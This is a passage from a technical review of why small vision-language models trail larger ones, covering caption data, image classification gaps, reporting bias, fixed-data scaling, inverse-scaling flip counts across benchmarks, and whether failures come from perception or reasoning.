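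Improving the quality of captions, rather than their number, made little difference. One set came from the web, averaged 10 words per caption and included entries like "front panel bracket cover for suzuki". The other came from people who described each picture aloud for at least a minute, and averaged 169 words. When the language model also learned from the captions, the web set led to a fine-grained score of 73.4% and the spoken descriptions to 72.3%. Neither set had more than a million images, so the spoken descriptions may have covered too few species and breeds to help.

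### Small models and plain image classification

A vision-language model is often worse at recognising objects than its own vision encoder. Encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP learn to match images with captions and can classify a picture without generating text. The software turns each candidate label into a phrase such as "a photo of a rose", and CLIP picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. On the questions above, the 7B Molmo model scored 68.4% and its CLIP encoder 86.7%.

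The gap is much wider for some very small models. Toktassyn and Park (2026), in *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs*, compared three that write their answers with two that score labels directly. They used CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and DTD, a set of textures in 47 classes. These are the accuracies in percent, before and after the fine-tuning described below:

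| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-100 | DTD | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | DTD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM (writes) | 0.26B | 13.5 | 7.8 | 39.7 | 39.0 |
| MobileVLM V2 (writes) | 1.7B | 27.4 | 4.0 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| PaliGemma (writes) | 3B | 22.9 | 21.5 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| OpenCLIP (scores labels) | 0.43B | 87.3 | 67.8 | | |
| SigLIP (scores labels) | 0.65B | 80.8 | 71.0 | | |

Random guessing would score 1% on CIFAR-100 and about 2% on the texture dataset. PaliGemma contains a SigLIP encoder, so poor vision probably doesn't explain its low scores.

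Toktassyn and Park propose that small models fall behind because they have trouble turning what they recognise into the exact label. A model that writes freely may answer "fish" when the label is "aquarium fish", and the test marks it wrong. Many labels also span several tokens, all of which the model must get right. With an 80% chance on each of three tokens, it would produce the whole label only 51% of the time. They argue that both problems come from a shortage of classification examples in the data for visual instruction tuning, which leaves small models inclined to write captions.

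### Where the explanation comes from

Toktassyn and Park cite two earlier studies for this view. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) gives the fuller account. It isn't independent of the fine-grained study, because Ghosh and Schmidt co-wrote both.

Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly named the object in an ImageNet photograph 22.8% of the time, while its CLIP encoder chose the correct label from 1,000 options 74.8% of the time. Rewording the question changed LLaVA's score by about 3 points at most. Its score rose to 35.3% when they replaced its written answer with whichever of the 1,000 names it gave the highest probability. Correcting for names that were probable even without the image raised the score to 47.6%. Letting LLaVA write any answer therefore accounted for up to half of the gap between it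 and CLIP.

A simple linear classifier trained on the activations of LLaVA's last layer identified the class 77.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for a similar classifier trained on CLIP's own output. Most of the class information from the encoder was therefore still present after the language backbone. (Toktassyn and Park describe this as a test of the vision encoder, for which the result would be much less surprising.) However, the classifier was trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, so the result doesn't show that LLaVA could have used this information without similar training.

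Zhang and colleagues then gave LLaVA that training, in the form of ordinary questions and written answers. Training only the connector raised its accuracy to 85.7%, level with a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same data. They also found that models did better on classes whose names appeared more often in their training data. Size mattered much less, as the 13B LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.3%, only 1.5 points more than the 7B, and BLIP-2, with a 2.7B language model, scored 25.3%.

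This comes close to showing directly that training data, more than size, limits performance on plain classification. The language model needed only a connector trained on the right examples, with no extra parameters or changes to its own weights.

### Why two of the three fixes failed

Toktassyn and Park tried three remedies on their small models. The one that needed the fewest resources was constrained decoding, which at each step allows only tokens that continue a valid label, so the model cannot answer with a synonym or a caption. They report that accuracy improved only marginally, but they give no figures.

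Another approach was to put more information in the prompt. For the textures, adding about 500 tokens of class definitions cut PaliGemma's accuracy from 21.5% to 1.3% and raised MobileVLM's only slightly, from 4.0% to 4.7%. For CIFAR-100, MobileVLM had to choose one of 20 broad groups and then one of the five classes within it. Its accuracy fell from 27.4% to 11.9%, mostly because it chose the right group only 23.6% of the time.

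Only fine-tuning with QLoRA worked. This method compresses the model's original weights, keeps them fixed and trains a small set of added ones. One short pass over the training images raised accuracy by 22 to 49 points (see table). On the textures, it also made MobileVLM faster, because the model learned to write a short class name and stop.

Toktassyn and Park draw conflicting conclusions from these results. Because constrained decoding failed, they conclude that the models' visual representations and knowledge of the classes are weak. Because fine-tuning succeeded, they conclude that the representations were mostly fine and that the problem was decoding. The results make more sense if "decoding" covers two problems. A model may write something that isn't on the list, which constrained decoding prevents. It may also never have learned which name goes with which pattern of activations, and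 neither a restricted vocabulary nor a longer prompt can teach that. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since LLaVA still did much worse than its encoder when limited to the 1,000 valid names.

Toktassyn and Park also say that fine-tuning closed most of the gap, but this is true only in some cases. MobileVLM made up about three quarters of its deficit to OpenCLIP on the textures, but only about 40% on CIFAR-100. Training was brief, and MobileVLM was still improving on the textures when it ended, so more examples might well have helped.

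### What captions leave out

More data helps only if it contains what the model lacks. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary captions systematically omit certain information because of reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant. Someone posting a picture from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. Similarly, people captioning a photo of a cat and a dog would rarely mention that it contains no parrots or that the cat is on the left.

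They searched three sets of training data for words about position, number, negation and time (before or after). They then read 100 matches of each kind to see how many really described the picture, since "jeans under $25" says nothing about where the jeans are. This gave the following estimates, in percent of examples:

| Training data | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
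| LAION-2B, captions from the web | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The search covered only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so the true share of captions that mention position must be higher than 0.1%. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is two million. Kamath and colleagues reply that models need more examples of such relations than of most concepts, because a relation can look very different from one image to the next. A scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam", whereas a black shoe and a black horse at least share a colour. The word "black" alone also appears in 3.2% of the web captions. Captions that mention a position tend to do so after naming the main objects, so a model like CLIP can match the caption to its image without using the position.

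If training data sets the limit, adding more captions of the same kind should help very little. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. Earlier work had found that error on ImageNet falls steeply as such models and their data grow. Scores on a four-way choice about the position of two household objects stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Error on negation stayed at about 87%, worse than guessing, because the models ignored the word "not". Only counting clearly improved. Adding web captions translated from other languages didn't help either.

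These results are for models that match images to captions, and the title of the paper claims more than its results support for models that write answers. This is how some of those did, in percent:

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 47.1 | 84.6 | 24.2 | 67.5 |
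| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Going from 7B to 13B raised LLaVA-1.5's position score by 24 points with the same visual training data, so size clearly can help with something that captions rarely mention. Its counting and time scores barely changed, and its negation score fell. Going from Qwen-VL to Qwen2-VL, both at 7B, brought larger gains of 51 points on position and 32 on negation. Qwen's developers haven't published the training data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better examples and how much from a better design.

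People can supply the missing information in captions when the instructions ask for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions used for COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, two captions in 100 contained a negation and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for positions, counts, negations and time, those figures rose to 52 and 44. Asking only for positions and counts produced few negations and almost no mentions of time. Requiring at least 50 words per caption doubled the mentions of position and number but produced no negations.

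Having a stronger model write the examples doesn't avoid the problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's data and was instructed to mention counts and positions, but it often got them wrong, for instance by confusing left and right. Small models that learn from larger ones may repeat such errors.

The evidence that better captions would produce a better model is thinner. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to train a model from scratch on such captions, so they fine-tuned the 13B LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 50.7% with the usual mix, in which 7% of examples involve counting, and to 54.4% with 39% counting examples. The difference between the two mixes is about 19 questions out of 507. More counting examples seem to help, but this experiment closed less than a tenth of the gap to the human baseline of 100%, which was set by pairs of people.

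### Identical data at six sizes

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained six mixture-of-experts models, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on the same 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. The models have no vision encoder, only a single layer that converts image patches into vectors. They also had no visual instruction tuning, so on multiple-choice questions Wu and colleagues took the option that the model found most probable. These are some of the zero-shot scores, in percent:

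| Test | 71M | 340M | 874M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general) | 27.1 | 35.0 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 14.9 | 16.0 | 29.3 | 41.2 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 25.8 | 31.2 | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| CountBench (counting) | 8.7 | 15.2 | 20.4 | 34.1 |
| MMStar (general) | 27.8 | 24.6 | 28.9 | 30.2 |
| OmniSpatial (spatial reasoning) | 21.9 | 22.9 | 23.9 | 22.8 |

Increasing model size while keeping the training data fixed doubled the MMBench score and roughly quadrupled the CountBench score. The strict version of the data view, that size hardly matters once the data are the same, is therefore wrong for models this small.

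Scores on MMStar and most of the spatial tests barely changed with model size. On MMStar, this is more likely because the test was too hard for all six models than because larger models share the gaps of smaller ones, as the data view predicts. Most MMStar questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%, and all six models scored close to that. Among the LLaVA-NeXT models in Prism, which had visual instruction tuning, the 34B model scored 14 points higher on MMStar than the 7B model.

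The prompt matters too. When Wu and colleagues put three worked examples in it, the 3B model's score on OmniSpatial rose from 22.8% to 37.0%, while the 71M model stayed at 22%. A zero-shot comparison therefore missed the larger model's advantage on the spatial tests. On MMStar, scores differed little by model size even with the examples, at 29.5% for the smallest model and 30.5% for the largest.

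Wu and colleagues also trained all six models with only 25 billion tokens of image data, keeping the text the same. For the 3B model, they report how this affected the image tests. This allows a comparison between adding data and adding parameters:

| Test | Worked examples in prompt | 71M, full image data | 3B, a third of the image data | 3B, full image data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 1 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 39.7 |
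| CountBench | 0 | 8.7 | 16.7 | 34.1 |
| MMBench | 3 | 27.3 | 42.9 | 54.7 |
| MMStar | 3 | 29.5 | 28.7 | 30.5 |

On reading text, the 3B model trained on a third of the image data did no better than a model trained on all of it with about a fortieth as many active parameters. Tripling the data helped as much as the increase in size. Counting also improved a great deal with both more data and a larger model, while on MMBench the increase in size helped more than twice as much as the extra data.

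A large model can thus lose nearly all of its advantage on a task if it is trained on too few of the right images. It is harder to say whether enough of them would let a small model catch up, because Wu and colleagues report image-test scores for the smaller amounts of image data only at 3B. The 71M model was trained on three times as much image data as the weaker 3B model and still read text no better, so more data of the same kind may not help much at that size.

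## The view that averages overstate the effect of size

A fourth view is that the gap between small and large models may be less general than average scores suggest. A benchmark score is an average over many kinds of question, so a larger model can lead on the average while losing to a smaller one on some of them. Qwen3-VL 32B, for example, lost to the 4B model on the tiny objects in GroundingME. If such losses are common, a ten-point lead on a benchmark is weak evidence of how the two models would compare on any one task.

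Researchers first collected cases like these in text-only models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gathers tasks on which larger language models did worse and lists four common causes, including relying on memorised information instead of the prompt and solving an easier task that resembles the intended one. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), however, performance on six of eleven such tasks fell up to a certain model size and then rose again.

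Saxena and colleagues searched systematically for inverse scaling in vision-language models, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They used standard benchmarks, with no questions designed to make large models fail.

### Counting flips

Saxena and colleagues tested 19 models from four families: six sizes of Qwen3-VL, eight of InternVL3.5, three of Gemma 3 and two of Molmo 2. Each model answered the same 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, zero-shot and with thinking mode off. The benchmarks' creators had already sorted the questions into kinds, such as organic chemistry or landmarks, and Saxena and colleagues compared every pair of sizes within a family on each kind.

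For each comparison they counted two sorts of disagreement. One is the number of questions that the smaller model gets right and the larger gets wrong, and the other is the number that the larger gets right and the smaller gets wrong. The difference is the net flip count:

*net* = (only the smaller model right) − (only the larger model right)

Questions that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out, so the net count divided by the number of questions is the difference in accuracy. Unlike the accuracies, the two counts also show how often the models disagree, which matters for judging whether a difference could be luck.

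Their strongest case comes from BLINK, a benchmark of visual tasks that people find easy, such as judging which of two boxes fits a pizza better or which of two pieces fills the gap in a picture (Fu, 2024). On the 150 jigsaw questions, Qwen3-VL 4B scored 84% and the 30B mixture-of-experts model 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The 4B model solved 45 puzzles that the 30B model missed, and the 30B model solved 9 that the 4B model missed.

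Saxena and colleagues counted a comparison as inverse scaling if it covered at least 20 questions and had a net of 5 or more. The four families yield 47 pairs of sizes, and 222 kinds of question met the 20-question minimum, which makes 10,434 comparisons.

### Where the cases are

They found 375 cases, or 3.6% of all comparisons. The last column of the table shows how many remained when both models reasoned step by step, a control described below.

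| Benchmark | Content | Comparisons | Cases | Rate | Cases left after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | Visual perception, often across several images | 658 | 95 | 14.4% | 40 |
| MMT-Bench | Many visual tasks | 1,504 | 87 | 5.8% | 22 |
| MME | Yes-or-no questions on recognition | 658 | 35 | 5.3% | 17 |
| MMBench | General | 282 | 14 | 5.0% | 1 |
| MMMU | University subjects | 5,076 | 115 | 2.3% | 9 |
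| AI2D | Science diagrams | 611 | 9 | 1.5% | 3 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 235 | 3 | 1.3% | 2 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 1,410 | 17 | 1.2% | 2 |

Inverse scaling is most common where a larger model gains little overall, which seems to be why BLINK stands out. From the 4B to the 32B Qwen3-VL, average accuracy on BLINK rose only from 66.4% to 66.7%. When the average is flat, a gain on one kind of question has to come with a loss on another. On AI2D, the same increase in size raised accuracy from 83.4% to 87.9%, which leaves less room for losses.

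Thirteen kinds of question produced cases in at least three of the four families. One of them, which asks whether a camera moved left or right between two frames of a video, did so in all four. Repetition across independent developers is some evidence that the cause lies in the task, but the standard is lenient because any pair of sizes counts, and InternVL3.5 alone has 28 pairs. Questions about emotion meet it with three cases, none with a net above 6. Only four kinds of question meet it if the net must be at least 10, and none do if it must be at least 20.

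### How much a case shows

The larger model was ahead by a net of 5 or more in 5,000 of the 10,434 comparisons (47.9%), about 13 times as often as the smaller model led by that much. It was ahead by any margin in 74.8%.

Many of the 375 cases could also be due to luck. If two models are equally good at a kind of question, each disagreement between them is like a coin toss. Suppose they disagree on 15 questions. The smaller model will win at least 10, for a net of 5 or more, about 15% of the time. The 45-to-9 split in the jigsaw comparison would happen by chance less than once in a million times. Saxena and colleagues ran this test on every case and found a probability below 0.05 in 133 of the 375. Among the 183 cases with a net of 5 to 7, only 19 had a probability that low.

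Even those figures make the cases look stronger than they are, because Saxena and colleagues chose them for their large nets and then tested them on the same answers. With thousands of comparisons, some large nets will appear by chance. They corrected for this with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%. Of the 375 cases, 54 remained significant when they corrected for those cases alone, and 16 when they corrected for all 10,434 comparisons, which is fairer because the cases came from that pool. In the same test in the other direction, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons.

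A fixed threshold also corresponds to very different score gaps on small and large sets of questions. A net of 5 is a difference of 0.45 points on the 1,109 MMBench questions about coarse perception, but 25 points on a set of 20. One of the paper's examples of erratic scaling comes from a small set. On 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5 climbs to 62.1% at 38B and then drops to 27.6% at 241B, the same score as the 1B model. The paper lists no case for any pair of InternVL3.5 models on the 364 questions about that subject in another part of the benchmark, so the drop probably reflects those 29 questions more than the subject. In music, however, InternVL3.5's 14B model trails its 8B model on both parts.

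Identical runs can also give different counts. Saxena and colleagues repeated six of their strongest comparisons on another computer cluster, with the same prompts and with the models always choosing the most likely token. The nets moved by up to 11, more than twice the threshold for a case. These six cases are still clearly real, since their average net was 31.5 both times. Their nets also stayed positive when the researchers reordered the answer options, although the net for the 4B model's jigsaw lead over the 32B fell from 30 to 9. A case with a net of 5 or 6 could disappear under shifts this large, and Saxena and colleagues did not repeat the weak cases.

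Finally, the 375 cases are not independent, because one unusually good or bad score can produce several of them. On MMT-Bench's questions about driving scenes, Qwen3-VL 235B did worse than all five smaller models, so one poor result produced five cases. In Saxena and colleagues' example, a question about traffic lights, the 2B model correctly answered red and the 235B model answered yellow. On the jigsaw questions, the six Qwen3-VL models scored 65%, 84%, 71%, 60%, 62% and 71% from smallest to largest. The 4B model's 84% produced four cases because it beat all four larger models. Counting each kind of question once per model family reduces the 375 cases to 171.

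### Which model counts as larger

Saxena and colleagues ordered the models by total parameters, but mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. By active parameters, Qwen3-VL 30B is slightly smaller than the 4B model that beat it in the headline jigsaw case. However, the 4B model also beat the 32B model, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, by 22 points on the same puzzles, so the result does not depend on the 30B comparison alone.

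Leaving out all mixture-of-experts models reduces the count to 193 cases in 5,550 comparisons across 25 pairs of sizes, so the rate is still about 3.5%. Eight kinds of question still repeat in at least three families. Mixture-of-experts models thus don't create the phenomenon, but they inflate it when the larger model has less than twice the *active* parameters of the smaller one. Saxena and colleagues found a rate of 6.1% in such comparisons. When they removed them, 239 cases remained, at a rate of 2.9%.

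The gap in size matters more for the question of why small models fall behind. Saxena and colleagues compared the smallest with the largest model in each of the three families that have more than two sizes:

| Comparison | Kinds of question | Smaller model ahead by 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B and 235B | 222 | 4 |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 222 | 5 |
| InternVL3.5, 1B and 241B | 222 | 0 |

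Reversals, where a smaller model beats a larger one, occur mostly between neighbouring or middle sizes. An 8B model may well do worse than a 4B model on a particular task, so anyone choosing between them has good reason to test both. A 235B model should do at least about as well as a 2B model on nearly everything these benchmarks cover.

### When the smaller model is only guessing

A smaller model can have a positive net without being good at the task. In the repeated runs, Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B both got 51.9% of the camera-direction questions right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The 32B model got 24.1%, so far below 50% that it must have picked up some information about the direction and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. It may be reporting how the scene shifts in the frame, which is the opposite of how the camera moves.

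In another BLINK task, the model must pick the real photograph out of four images. InternVL3.5 2B scored 23.5%, about chance, and the 30B mixture-of-experts model scored 2.3%. The larger model may have systematically avoided the real photograph or often given no usable answer. Either way, the 2B model gains a net of about 30 in the flip count by guessing. Five of the ten strongest cases in the paper come from these two tasks.

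Saxena and colleagues checked whether the larger models' mistakes were real. Three of them labelled 127 questions that a smaller model had got right and a larger one wrong, and judged 84.3% to be genuine errors by the larger model. They attributed the rest to wrong or ambiguous answer keys. The sample deliberately oversampled questions that a judge model had flagged as dubious, so the true share of genuine errors is probably higher. But the check does not establish whether the smaller model knew the answer or guessed it.

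### Reversals in the developers' own scores

Reversals also appear in scores that developers publish. Saxena and colleagues point to three in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. The clearest is on CountBench, a test of counting objects in photographs, where the ordinary versions get worse from 2B to 8B:

| Version | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B (3B active) | 32B | 235B (22B active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
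| Ordinary | 88.4 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| Thinking | 84.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 93.7 |

The ordinary versions' scores form the U shape that researchers had seen in text-only models. The thinking versions improve steadily from 2B to 8B. The 8B model gains 11 points from its training in written reasoning, so its design and size evidently don't prevent it from counting the objects. The drop seems to come from how the ordinary version learned to answer immediately. The Qwen team does not comment on the drop.

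The other two reversals are on BLINK, where the 8B model scored 69.1% and the 32B model 67.3%, and on VLMsAreBlind, where the 32B model scored 87.0% and the 235B model 80.4%. A similar reversal occurred on ODinW-13, an object detection benchmark in which the model must find every object of the listed categories. The 4B model scored 48.2, the 8B model 44.7 and the 32B model 46.6.

The order of the models in the BLINK example changes with the prompts, the settings and the tasks included. When Saxena and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, the 8B model came last with 65.9%, slightly behind the 4B (66.4%) and the 32B (66.7%). In *The Cost of Language* (2026), which covers six of BLINK's fourteen tasks, the 4B model averaged 76% and the 8B model 73%. The sizes compared scored close to each other in all three evaluations.

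*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Scaling Law Paradox" based on similarly close scores. The study tested 20 models on ten tasks that children of six or seven do easily, such as reading a clock or following one line through a tangle. Three children averaged 95.3. Qwen3-VL scored 34.3 at 4B, 38.6 at 8B and 36.3 at 30B. The decline from 8B to 30B is about 12 of the 500 questions, well within what chance would produce, and the 30B model again has only 3 billion active parameters. In the same table, LLaVA-NeXT improves from 23.8 at 8B to 30.1 at 72B. These results are better evidence that size helps little with such tasks than that it hurts.

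*Visual Room 2.0* (2025) reports a similar pattern on another benchmark. From the 2B to the 32B Qwen3-VL, the perception score rose only from 0.80 to 0.84, while the score for what the benchmark calls cognition rose from 0.65 to 0.75. When a sixteenfold increase in size raises a score by only 0.04, either of two neighbouring sizes can easily score higher than the other.

### When both models reason step by step

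Direct answering may especially disadvantage larger models if they can work out an answer but have to reply with a single letter. To test this, Saxena and colleagues reran both models in all 375 cases with an added instruction to think step by step before answering.

The smaller model's median lead fell from 8 to 0. It still led by at least 5 in 96 cases, the larger model led by at least 5 in 101, and neither led by that much in 178. The larger models now correctly answered 43.5% of the questions they had previously lost. Their accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 points and the smaller models' fell by 3.9, so much of the change came from small models doing worse when they had to write out their reasoning.

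The effect differed greatly between benchmarks. Reversals persisted in 40 of 95 BLINK cases and 17 of 35 MME cases, but in only 8 of 105 on the MMMU test split, where the larger model took the lead in 41. Saxena and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps more when the difficulty is in working from what the model has recognised than when it is in getting the answer out of the image, but they did not test this.

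Some of the shrinkage comes from how the cases were selected, not from reasoning. A case enters the list because its net was high on one run, so part of that net is often luck, and a second run with the original prompt would have lowered many of the nets too. The same problem affects the contrast between BLINK and MMMU, but less. The median net was 7 for MMMU's cases and 10 for BLINK's, so more of the MMMU cases may have been noise from the start.

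### Possible causes

Saxena and colleagues offer four hypotheses and don't claim to have established any of them. One, that larger models lose particular perceptual skills, mostly restates the finding. Another is that larger models choose plausible wrong answers more easily. In one MMMU question, a share costs $35, pays no dividend and should be worth $45 in a year. The expected return is 10/35, or 28.57%. The 4B Gemma 3 chose that answer, but the 12B model chose 27.39%. Most MMMU cases like this one disappear when the models reason step by step, which fits the hypothesis, since a model that calculates the return is less likely to choose a wrong answer because it looks plausible.

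Written reasoning can also lead a large model to a wrong answer. Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B both chose correctly when asked to find the real photograph among four images. The 235B model examined each image in turn and rejected the real one because its texture looked "almost too perfect". It gave the same wrong answer without the written reasoning.

The other two hypotheses concern mixture-of-experts designs and training data. The 3.5% rate among ordinary models rules out mixture-of-experts designs as a general explanation. Differences in training data, such as those between the sizes of Gemma 3, are a plausible cause, but Saxena and colleagues could not separate them from the effect of size.

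Differences in the vision encoder explain little of why the smaller model did better in these 375 cases. In 271 of them, the two models have encoders of the same type and size. In 50 more, all from InternVL3.5, the larger model has an encoder about 18 times as big. Gemma 3's three models share one frozen encoder, so its 26 cases must come from the language backbone, the connector or their training. In the most extreme of the 26, the 4B model scored 39 points higher than the 27B on 71 school questions about basic economics. When the models reasoned step by step, the smaller one stayed ahead in only 2 of the 26.

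Saxena and colleagues propose isolating the effect of parameter count by training models of several sizes with one fully published recipe. Counting flips between these models would show whether reversals still appear when data and training are the same. If they mostly disappeared, the cause would be differences in how developers train each size.

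## Do small models fail at seeing or at reasoning?

Suppose a small model extracts the right facts from the image on 80% of questions and would reason correctly from the right facts on 60% of questions. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it answers 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of questions correctly. A model with the two rates swapped also gets 48%, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model's main weakness is vision or reasoning. If the failures are not independent, the same two rates could produce any score from 40%, when no question has both failures, to 60%, when every vision failure falls on a question the model would have got wrong anyway.

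Researchers therefore try to replace or bypass one of the stages. Suppose a large model succeeds 90% of the time at each stage and scores 81%. Giving the first small model the large one's reasoning would raise its score from 48% to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, while giving it the large one's vision would raise it to only 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. For the second small model, the two results would be reversed. The gains of 24 and 6 points account for 30 of the 33 points between the models, and the last 3 appear only if researchers replace both stages. The share of a gap that they attribute to reasoning thus depends slightly on which stage they replace first.

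If small models fall behind only because of weaker language understanding and reasoning, they should recognise what is in an image about as well as large models do, and help with reasoning should close most of the gap. If a small backbone also weakens perception, recognition should improve with backbone size even when the encoder stays the same, and a gap should remain on mostly visual tasks even with extra reasoning.

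### What each kind of test can show

The simplest test is to read a model's mistakes and label each one. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) labeled the errors in written solutions to logical puzzles and attributed more than 80% of them to incorrect reasoning over visual information. That label could cover both misreading a pattern in the picture and drawing the wrong conclusion from it, so the result doesn't settle whether the failures came from seeing or reasoning. Labels also vary with the judge. In EGM, three judge models disagreed widely about how many failures came from faulty references.

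Jin and colleagues also broke the problems into smaller questions, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Some were visual, such as whether two shapes in a figure are similar, and others were textual, such as solving an equation once its numbers are known. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions, possibly because o4-mini wrote harder ones. A more telling result is that a model's score on the visual questions predicted its score on the full problems better than its score on the textual questions did.

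Two-stage tests measure how much a stronger describer or reasoner would help. But when a description omits a detail, they can't show whether the describer failed to detect it or detected it and left it out.

Another method is to read the answer from the encoder's image vectors without using the language model. If this works, the vectors contained the information. Failure is weaker evidence that the information was missing, because a better way of reading the vectors might have found it.

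Finally, researchers can let the model write out more reasoning. The encoder's output stays the same, so if the model now gets a question right, other than by luck, the image vectors must already have held enough information to answer it. But the model can use those vectors again with every token it writes, so longer reasoning may improve how well it reads the image as well as its logic.

### Two two-stage tests that seem to disagree

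Qiao and colleagues concluded from Prism that perception hardly depends on backbone size, but Endo and Yeung-Levy found that shrinking the describing model reduced performance about as much as shrinking the reasoning model. Endo and Yeung-Levy's two losses are comparable because they shrank both models by the same factor. Qiao and colleagues used reasoning models from different developers, so their test has no comparable measurement of the loss from using a smaller reasoning model.

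Besides the differences in backbone size and training, the strength of the reasoner could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose one describer conveys the necessary facts 90% of the time and another 80%. A reasoner that answers correctly half the time when it has those facts gives scores of 45% and 40%, a gap of 5 points. A reasoner that does so 90% of the time gives 81% and 72%, a gap of 9. When Llama-3-70B replaced GPT-3.5 as the reasoner in Prism, the 7B describer's lead over the 1.8B one on MMStar grew to 3.9 points. This is close to the 3.3-point drop that Endo and Yeung-Levy found between similar sizes, 8B and 1.7B.

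In Prism, the reasoner wrote the question-specific request for a description, so a stronger reasoner could also obtain a better one. Endo and Yeung-Levy used fixed requests, which separate seeing from reasoning more cleanly.

### Comparing models with their own encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, each pairing the same 7B language model, Vicuna, with a different encoder. The developers had trained only the connector, so the encoder in each model is identical to the one Fu and colleagues tested on its own.

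In one task, the model sees two photographs of the same scene in different light or from different angles. A dot marks a point in the first, and four lettered dots mark points in the second. To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues took its vector at each dot and chose the lettered dot whose vector pointed in the direction closest to that of the reference. The full model received both photographs in one image, along with the question in words. These are the results for two of the encoders, CLIP and DINOv2 (which learned from images without captions), in percent:

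| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 alone | Model with DINOv2 | CLIP alone | Model with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two photographs | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Same part of two similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Parts with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Which object is nearer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Which painting shares a style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
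| Odd one out among 3D objects | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

The full models mostly scored near or below chance, and some barely used the photograph. The CLIP model picked the nearer object 62.3% of the time with the photograph and 61.8% with a blank image.

However, the comparison favours the encoder. Fu and colleagues supplied the position of each circle and the rule for comparing them, and for the question about distance they trained a small network on labelled depth images. The full model had to understand the question, find five small labelled circles in a low-resolution image, compare them and answer with a letter.

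Fu and colleagues therefore looked for where the information gets lost. The same readout method worked on the vectors inside the connector and most of the language model's layers, so the information had reached the language model. They then added trainable vectors to the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples of the task, which helped only slightly. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks, and on the matching tasks its attention shifted towards the dots and their labels.

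A supporter of the first view could call this a failure of the language model. Endo and Yeung-Levy would call it a failure of perception, since the backbone does not extract what it needs from the vectors. The two views partly disagree about where perception ends and reasoning begins. Other work also suggests that the backbone does part of the visual processing. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied three models with CLIP encoders and found evidence that the language model can make up for weak image features. A larger backbone might be better at this. According to *Seeing but Not Believing*, the deeper layers of vision-language models often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong, though a model can attend to the right place and still miss the right detail.

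The study gives no evidence about the effect of model size, because its four main models are all 7B and the others that Fu and colleagues tried (Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL) differ in too many other ways.

### Whether the loss shrinks with size

*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) compared models of different sizes on visual puzzles. In each puzzle, six pictures follow a hidden rule, such as "a person is performing a jump on a motorcycle", and six do not. The model must decide whether a thirteenth picture follows the rule. The OpenWorld set has 500 test puzzles about general concepts, and the HOI set has 800 about people interacting with objects.

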